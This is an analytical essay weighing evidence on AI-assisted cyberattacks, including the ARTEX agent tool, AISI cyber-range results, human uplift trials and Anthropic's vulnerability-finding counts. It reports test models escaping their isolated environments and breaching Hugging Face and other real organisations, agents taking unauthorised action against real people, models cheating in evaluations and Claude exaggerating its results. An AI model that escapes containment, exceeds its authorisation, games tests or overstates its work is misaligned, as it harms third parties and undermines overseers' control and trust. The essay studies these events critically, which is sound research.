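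Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. Publishing the indicators wouldn't help much with this, since a network address doesn't show whether the attackers could have managed without AI. Her question is more pressing because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, as Anthropic acknowledges in its report.

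The closest we have to an answer is Klein's estimate that the campaign would have taken about ten people. If he is right, the AI provided substantial throughput uplift. It's less clear that it provided capability uplift, because a state that wants to spy on 30 organisations can probably find ten hackers. The campaign would most likely have been possible without AI, but slower or smaller.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the American technology company Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer could watch them. She suspects that they wanted to be noticed, though this is speculation. More careful groups would use a private model, so no AI developer could report on them.

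### Attacks on three governments

By December 2026, reports of AI-assisted attacks had become common enough to appear as background in other stories. *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, mentions in one sentence that "separate AI-assisted cyberattacks" had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't explain what the AI did.

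The Canadian government disclosed a little more. According to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026), officials found a breach of the online system for export permits on 25 November, after noticing unauthorised activity elsewhere in the government's networks. This activity "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools. The government did not name the attackers or say whether they had taken any information. It said such tools help attackers find and use known weaknesses more quickly, which is plausible in general but doesn't identify the stage of this attack at which AI may have helped.

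The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October, shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. It spoke of "an AI generated cyber campaign". Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) gives this some independent support, reporting that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, had detected an AI attack tool called ARTEX. If that is correct, the evidence that AI was used is stronger than in Canada's case, where the public has only the government's impression.

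The boldest claim came from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had "enabled" an attack that disrupted the welfare and pensions department and forced some services offline. Taken literally, this means the attack would have failed without AI. But the reports of his remarks contain no details that support this reading, and he may have meant only that the attackers used AI.

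All three governments reported interrupted services, but this is also poor evidence of what the AI achieved, because the length of an outage depends partly on how cautious the defenders are. Canada's permit system was offline while staff installed protections, and the Commission took its own applications down. Canada did not link its case to the other two, although press reports often present the three as a series.

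Governments can disclose more than this. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the American security company Tenable, reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. These figures describe results at three points in the attack, but they don't show how long a human team would have needed.

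### The warnings about ARTEX

ARTEX, the tool in the Commission's case, is an open-source program in which several AI agents search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Its developer released it in July 2026, supposedly for authorised testing, and removed it in October after widespread abuse, but copies still circulate. It has no built-in model, so users connect it to an outside one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes an FBI notice of 13 November, for which the bureau analysed copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. Most of these copies used cheap models from DeepSeek. This is direct evidence that attackers used those models, which OpenAI or Anthropic could not have supplied from their own logs.

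Evidence that attacks succeeded needs more care, because reports can confuse attempts with access. In October attackers compromised a backup service from ConnectWise, an American software company, and tried to reach its customers' Microsoft accounts. News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication" against more than 2,250 customer environments. Infosecurity Magazine reported these attempts as access. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) distinguishes the two and adds that the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of those targeted.

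Reports about Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. According to iAfrica, CrowdStrike found that the group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites CrowdStrike as saying that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two figures may measure different things, but they give very different impressions of how well the tool works.

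Amazon had an unusual view of the attackers because it runs decoy systems, machines that exist only to attract and record intruders. These captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) notes that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have done on other systems. This matters because Claude had often exaggerated in the GTG-1002 campaign. The same article reports that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but notes that nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

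The FBI and CISA emphasise different things about the tool's effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA issued an alert about ARTEX and similar tools on 30 November. According to CISA, the tools don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, but let attackers work faster and against more organisations. This is a claim about throughput uplift. CISA bases it on "numerous incidents" it had responded to, but doesn't give a number.

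The FBI agrees about speed, reporting that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. It also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, which would be capability uplift. The published cases give little support to this claim. Vapor Panda is an espionage group, and Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to another established group aligned with China. South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. That case could be more informative if investigators find out what the suspects could do before they had the tool.

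The three-hour figure also lacks a comparison. It describes the fastest intrusions, and skilled intruders with ordinary tools are sometimes quick too. It would be more useful to compare the same group's typical times against similar targets before and after it adopted ARTEX.

Also on 30 November, the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift, in which all 55 of its field offices advise companies and public bodies on cyberdefence. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) attributes the campaign to the spread of tools like ARTEX. The campaign's size is a sign that the FBI takes the threat seriously, but it adds no new evidence about what the tools can do.

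### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got out of their isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models gained access to the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. Because this real intrusion grew out of a controlled experiment, it is hard to classify as purely experimental or purely real-world evidence.

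The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence of capability. The systems were real, and nobody had planted a way in for the models to find. OpenAI could also compare its records of what the models did with the damage. But the conditions were very different from those an ordinary criminal would face. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

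The incident was a failure of containment, so it is not evidence that attackers use AI and does not belong on a list of AI-enabled crimes. Asking whether the attack would have worked without AI makes little sense, because without the models there would have been no attack.

Even with such good records, it took two organisations to work out what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that its own models were behind the attack.

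Outside checks were partial too. OpenAI had CrowdStrike review its understanding of what the models did in both networks, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood were to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is valuable, but readers have to rely more heavily on OpenAI for anything before or after that week.

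OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into a real organisation's systems. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, gives the total number of test runs reviewed, which incident reports usually omit. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found the problem in six, a rate of about one in 23,500. This rate applies only to Anthropic's models in those test environments.

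Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). These cases are public only because Anthropic reviewed its logs and chose to publish what it found. Criminals don't do this, so there are probably criminal intrusions that used AI but that nobody has connected with it.

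Once such cases are public, they enter the same databases as deliberate attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, for example, has an entry for the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry explains that misconfigured tests were to blame, but someone who only counts entries would miss that.

### Two weak statistics

Percentages in this field often come from companies that sell protection. One example is the 135% rise in social engineering that Guo and colleagues link to ChatGPT. Their summary table cites the same three references for this figure and for the 260% rise in voice phishing, so it is hard to tell where either comes from. The 135% appears to come from Darktrace, a British company that sells email security. In 2023 Darktrace reported that "novel" social engineering emails, which it identified by their language,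 rose by 135% among its customers between January and February that year.

This is a much narrower claim than a 135% rise in social engineering. It covers one category of email, one company's customers and a change over a single month. Darktrace defined the category and also sells a product to stop such emails. Most importantly, unusual language doesn't show that a model wrote an email. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and may well have contributed, but the figure doesn't establish whether the attackers used AI, let alone at which stages or with what effect.

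A 2025 report from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security made the even broader claim that most ransomware attacks (in which a program locks a victim's files until someone pays) now involved AI. Security researchers challenged the report's method. Its publishers then temporarily withdrew it, according to a Tech Monitor article by David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro.

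It's hard to see how anyone could have established such a figure. The responders who investigate a ransomware attack can rarely tell whether a model helped to prepare it, and each AI developer can see only its own users' activity. A researcher could get a high percentage by counting every attack by any group that had ever used AI, but that would be little evidence that AI was used in any particular attack.

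Sancho thought the known cases of AI in ransomware were exceptions. He wrote soon after the GTG-1002 report and before ARTEX's release, so his view may no longer hold. The withdrawn report doesn't support his view, because problems with its method for showing that AI use is common are not evidence that it is rare.

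## What can a controlled experiment show?

Experimenters can choose the network, log every command and run the same attack repeatedly, while investigators of an incident must rely on the records the attack left behind. Most experiments on AI attackers record only how far an agent gets in an attack, and far fewer compare people with and without AI.

### The Last Ones

The best-documented cyber ranges belong to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. According to AISI, experts build each range as a chain of machines, services and flaws that starts once an attacker has gained access to the network. At Fennick, that would be just after Owen opened the invoice. The ranges therefore don't test whether a model can choose a victim or break into a network.

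AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The models had a budget of 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the start of that period, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the end, completed 9.8.

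The steps are not equally hard, so these averages need some care. The best single run in the study, which had a larger budget, completed 22 of the 32 steps. That is over two-thirds of the chain, but AISI estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 of 14 hours to get through those steps. On these figures, the completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. (The human time is itself uncertain. AISI's later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours.)

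The first complete run came in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a restricted-access Anthropic model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Since the three complete runs reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, about 14 short of completion.

A month later, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

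AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment. In the original study the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it either. AISI warned against concluding from this that AI was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on parts of the range that involved ordinary computing. A model that fails an early step is never tested on the later ones. The newer checkpoint then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

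### What a larger budget changes

All these results depend on how long the researchers let the model keep trying. In AISI's study, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 9.8 steps to about 16. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps.

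If that line continued, Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to finish all 32 steps. This is a crude extrapolation, particularly as the later steps seem to be harder. But it suggests how large the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was, since Mythos Preview sometimes finished within 100 million tokens.

Older models gained less from a larger token budget. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that many of them levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from mistakes and planned badly over long periods. Extra tokens mostly made their failures more expensive. Newer models make better use of the extra time, so a budget that was generous in 2024 may hide much of what they can do. AISI has since extended this work to software engineering, mathematics and other fields. The Decoder reports that no model AISI tested completed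 The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

Elicitation is the effort researchers put into getting a model's best performance. It includes the tools, instructions and budget they give the model. The budget is the easiest part for an attacker to copy, because it requires patience and a little money but no technical skill. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, and AISI put open models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on this test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses a joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, concludes that attackers no longer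 need one of a few closed models to break into weakly defended networks.

The qualification "weakly defended" matters because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In March 2026 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, vulnerable networks that an attacker had already entered.

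Tests on other ranges also suggest that models may not be reliable. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading models could exploit real flaws in web software and make progress through networks like those companies use. But the results varied a lot from run to run. The models also missed less obvious ways in, struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in, and left warning signs when the range had defences.

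### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that it expected ranges without defences to become too easy soon, and over the following months it built harder ones with the NCSC's advice. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, called Zero Energy.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of the design. The network has three separately administered parts for general business, network management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and individual computers run automatic protection. Each model started without login details, on a machine that could reach the network.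 It had to take administrative control of the research part and prove this by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

AISI had planted no route to that goal, so a model couldn't succeed by finding a route left by the designer, as it can in a CTF task. But if every model had failed, nobody could have said whether the models were too weak or the network was too secure.

They didn't all fail. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. (Mathur's article also introduces Zero Energy as a small, weakly defended network. That was AISI's description of The Last Ones, and the two ranges differ mainly in their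 defences.)

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These are machine hours, so they can't be compared directly with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones.

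AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. It was also surprised to see the models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### What the caveats do to the result

AISI listed many caveats. Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company, and others made it harder.

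| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against misuse switched off | Easier than with the public versions of the models |
| Automatic protection, but no human or AI responders | Easier |
| Some Windows protections off, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation | Easier |
| Security updates only from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network, though many real ones are further behind |
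| A router error that let the models reach protected services from the start | Easier |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear, since these can both help and hinder an intruder |
| A single narrow goal | Probably easier than finding and removing valuable data |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
| No human guidance, and no attempt to find the best tools or the largest useful budget | Harder |

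The router error is the most awkward of these. AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network and break into its outward-facing machines first, but the error let them pose as machines already inside and skip this step. AISI says that the models in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. The result therefore covers roughly the same part of an attack as The Last Ones does, the part after an intruder gets in. AISI plans to correct the error and test outside and inside starting positions separately.

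A real attacker would also exploit a badly configured router, so the models did nothing illegitimate. But AISI wanted to learn whether they could get through the outer defences, and the runs provide no evidence about that. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. When a range has no intended route, it is harder to say which solutions count as cheating, and evaluators have to read the records of a run as well as its score.

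An earlier exercise helps explain why the models had no internet access. In that exercise, which involved seven models and 122 runs, AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Some agents then took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Running Zero Energy offline avoided a repeat, but it also denied the models something that nearly every attacker uses.

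The absence of responders probably matters most. A security team might notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a median run and disconnect the machines involved. But the median time to notice real intruders in 2024 was 11 days, so a model that was no easier to detect than a human would have had plenty of time at many companies. In September 2026 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found almost no difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in their ability to evade detection, with scores of 52% and 51% respectively. Yet GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The improvement doesn't seem to have been in stealth, which a range without responders hardly tests.

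Irregular also reported no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". This result and AISI's could easily both be correct, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have, and its router gave the models a head start.

The Straits Times reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models, which might well do better with improved tools, a larger budget or human help. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because most of the defences missing from the experiment would lower that rate. Peter Haigh of the NCSC makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened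 organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British companies unaided. That last judgement relies on what the NCSC knows about those companies as well as on the experiment.

### How much ten or twelve runs can show

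A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of success. If its real chance were 15% or 50%, 3 successes in 10 would still be unsurprising. A confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small numbers of runs, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. With *k* successes in *n* runs, *p* = *k*/*n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

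(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When every run succeeds, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is 12/15.84, or 76%.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (first version) on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
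| Mythos Preview (newer version) on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) on Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap a good deal. If both versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap this large 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). AISI's conclusion that the newer version was stronger is still plausible, because that version also completed Cooling Tower, but 3 and 6 successes are far too few to show that the success rate doubled in a month.

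Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models were equally good, even three failures by the older one against twelve successes by the newer one would arise by chance only about once in 455 times. AISI had good reason to leave out the interrupted run of GPT-6 Astra, and counting it as a failure would only widen the interval to 65–99%.

All these intervals describe what would happen if AISI ran the same model on the same network again, with the same settings and, for Zero Energy, the same faulty router. They don't describe how often the model would succeed on other networks. The sample size for that question is the number of networks, and Zero Energy counts as one however many times a model attacks it. To estimate how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against companies like Fennick, AISI would need to test it on a varied set of networks drawn from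 something like the real population. Even one run on each of 30 networks would be more informative for this purpose than 30 runs on one.

A modest success rate can still be worrying, because an attacker may only need to succeed once. If the first version of Mythos Preview had an underlying success rate of 30% against a network like The Last Ones, someone who could run it five times would have an 83% chance of at least one success. At the low and high ends of the interval, that chance would be 44% and 99%. The calculation assumes that failed attempts alert nobody and that defenders change nothing between attempts. These assumptions hold on a range that researchers reset after each run, but often would not hold in a company.

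### What a human uplift study adds

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Researchers usually measure this with a human uplift study, which is designed like a medical trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks, and compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as the share of people who finish or the time they need.

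Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. They may be more skilled, more motivated or younger, and any of these could explain a better result. Random assignment tends to even out such differences as the groups get larger.

In a good cyber trial, the control group would also have search engines, published instructions and free security software, because attackers already have these tools. Comparing people who have AI with people who have nothing would measure the value of having any help at all.

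*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows what a controlled experiment takes in practice. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned some of them access to the leading models of the time, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Everyone could use the ordinary web, so the researchers blocked AI systems on the control group's laptops and on the network to keep that group from using chatbots.

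For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies about what goes wrong. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and fixed, numbered versions of the test set-up. Neither remedy solves the problem that trials take months to recruit for, run and analyse, by which time the models being tested are often out of date.

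### The cyber trials so far

The most relevant trial comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped people with offensive tasks set as capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. The participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours, and the AI tools were the leading chatbots of August 2025. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles even with it.

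AI can help people even when a trial finds no statistically significant uplift. If 2 of 20 people in a control group solve a puzzle and 6 of 20 in the AI group do, the success rate has tripled. But a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time if AI made no difference, so the result would not be statistically significant. With 10 of 100 and 30 of 100, the same tripling would be very strong evidence of uplift. Puzzles that nearly everyone fails are also little use for detecting uplift, because there are too few successes to compare. The RAND trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't turn ordinary people into capable hackers in a working day, but it doesn't rule out that they helped some of them a little.

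In April 2026, the same team gave the puzzles to the agent Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding.

This is a striking change in eight months, but the second study isn't an uplift trial, because it had no control group and the people using the AI were researchers. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That inference is reasonable for these puzzles, because a person had so little left to do. It is weaker for a real attack, in which someone also has to choose a target, break in, get past the AI developer's safeguards and decide what to do when a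 defender responds.

They also observed a model taking advantage of progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. They present this as a warning that attackers could build on each other's break-ins, and it may be one. But it also means that at least one run in the experiment didn't start from the same conditions as the others, so its time and cost were lower than they would have been without the earlier progress.

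NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 puzzles on the training platform Hack The Box, provides a much larger comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the 120 active teams with AI agents solved at least one puzzle, compared with 46% of the 958 active human-only teams. The article calls this possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but it lacks the crucial control because teams chose which category to enter. A team that has already connected an agent to its hacking tools probably has more experienced members than one that signed up out of curiosity.

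The analysis also left out teams that attempted nothing. Counting every registered team lowers the rates to about 56% and 33%, which narrows the gap a little. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and shrank towards the top. AI may help weaker teams more, perhaps by supplying skills they lack, but the same pattern would appear if the least committed teams had mostly entered without AI.

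Researchers have run similar studies on defence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people with little experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. Participants also said they learned a lot, though people are poor judges of how much they have learned. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) is a pilot study of repairing vulnerable code, with a design that attack trials could copy. Each participant repairs two programs with AI and two without, has 30 minutes for each, and can use the web throughout. Some participants repair each program with AI and others repair it without. Because the researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, differences in skill between participants matter less, and the study needs fewer people. The researchers don't tell participants where the flaw is, since finding it is part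 of the work.

None of these studies gives a sound estimate of how much the agents of late 2026 help an attacker. The RAND trial comes closest in design but tested chatbots that are more than a year old, and the newer evidence has no proper control group. A trial might produce a sound estimate by giving novices several days on a copy of a network like Fennick's, with a working security team. Half would have a current agent, and the rest the free hacking tools that the GTG-1002 attackers relied on.

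## What does it show when AI finds flaws in real software?

AI systems now find flaws in programs that millions of people use. This work differs from an ordinary experiment because the software is real and nobody planted the flaw. It also differs from an incident because the researchers search their own copy of the program, so there is no victim, no defender and no network to get through. A finding therefore shows only that the skill exists, and it becomes part of an incident only if somebody uses the flaw against a victim. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions one such case, in which Google confirmed that attackers had used a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

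Whether a finding helps attack or defence depends on who was running the model. If the maker of the office program that Fennick uses found the flaw this way, it would write a fix, whereas criminals who found it would exploit it through Owen's invoice.

The number of flaws that AI companies say their models have found has grown quickly. Google's agent found one flaw in SQLite in late 2024. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it claimed over 500, as Newport points out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* Anthropic (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", and by November its total for all Claude models was 37,966. These numbers count different things, because Google had confirmed its one flaw, while no outsider had yet checked most of the 37,966.

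### From suspicion to fix

A suspected flaw must pass several checks before a fix exists. The table shows these checks with the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard on 2 November 2026. The counts cover flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after such software.

| Link in the chain | What has to happen | Anthropic's count |
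|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | The model crashes the program or points to code it considers dangerous | 37,966 |
| Reproduced flaw | Someone else triggers the same fault | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed |
| Demonstrated exploit | Someone uses the flaw to do what an attacker would want | No count |
| Maintainers' confirmation | The maintainers agree that it is a security flaw | No count, but they had responded to 3,635 of 5,087 reports |
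| Judged severity | Someone who knows how people use the program rates the danger | Ratings for some findings only |
| Released fix | The maintainers publish a repaired version | 629 |

The 629 fixes are 1.7% of the suspected flaws. Most of the rest haven't been checked enough for anyone to know whether they are real, so the low percentage doesn't mean that they were mistakes.

The first big drop comes from a shortage of reviewers. Six security firms check findings by hand, and they had reviewed about a sixth of them. They judged 94.2% of those to be real, but the rate may not hold for the rest. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from Echo, a company that sells software security, that the reviewed findings in an earlier batch were unlikely to be a random sample. The share of all findings that are real could be anywhere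 from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are false, to 99%, if they are all genuine.

Even Anthropic's figure of 6,009 includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix, for example because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach.

The outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. It acknowledges that these may include false alarms. In October it had put the number of unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That number fell largely because Anthropic found it had reported many flaws more than once, as it explains in *About this dashboard* (2026).

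A maintainer may respond to a report without agreeing with it. The best-documented example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May 2026 its developers received a report of five supposed vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. They concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, found "barely any false positives" among these (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). In this case, the model was good at spotting bugs but much less reliable at judging which of them mattered for security.

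Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count demonstrated exploits, so the evidence for this link comes from a separate test. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. However, each attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, and Anthropic had removed several of the browser's protections. Anthropic also designed and ran the test.

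### Severity

Headline counts often include only flaws rated "high" or "critical" in severity, so it matters where the ratings come from. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had given 6,202 suspected flaws one of these ratings. Reviewers, mostly at the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic therefore estimated that the full set contained nearly 3,900 such flaws, which again assumes that the reviewed findings resemble the rest.

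Maintainers tend to rate flaws as less severe than the model does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but both sets of ratings come from Anthropic's records.

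Help Net Security describes a smaller set of 27 published flaws. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating. In one case, Mythos Preview reported that an attacker could take control of other users' work in a program called Temporal Server. The maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password. It's hard to tell from source code alone who is likely to have such a password, so even models that are very good at analysing code may keep making this kind of error.

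### How many flaws got fixed?

Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding, which is a code calculated from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This makes it difficult for Anthropic to change a claim afterwards, though it doesn't show that the claim was right.

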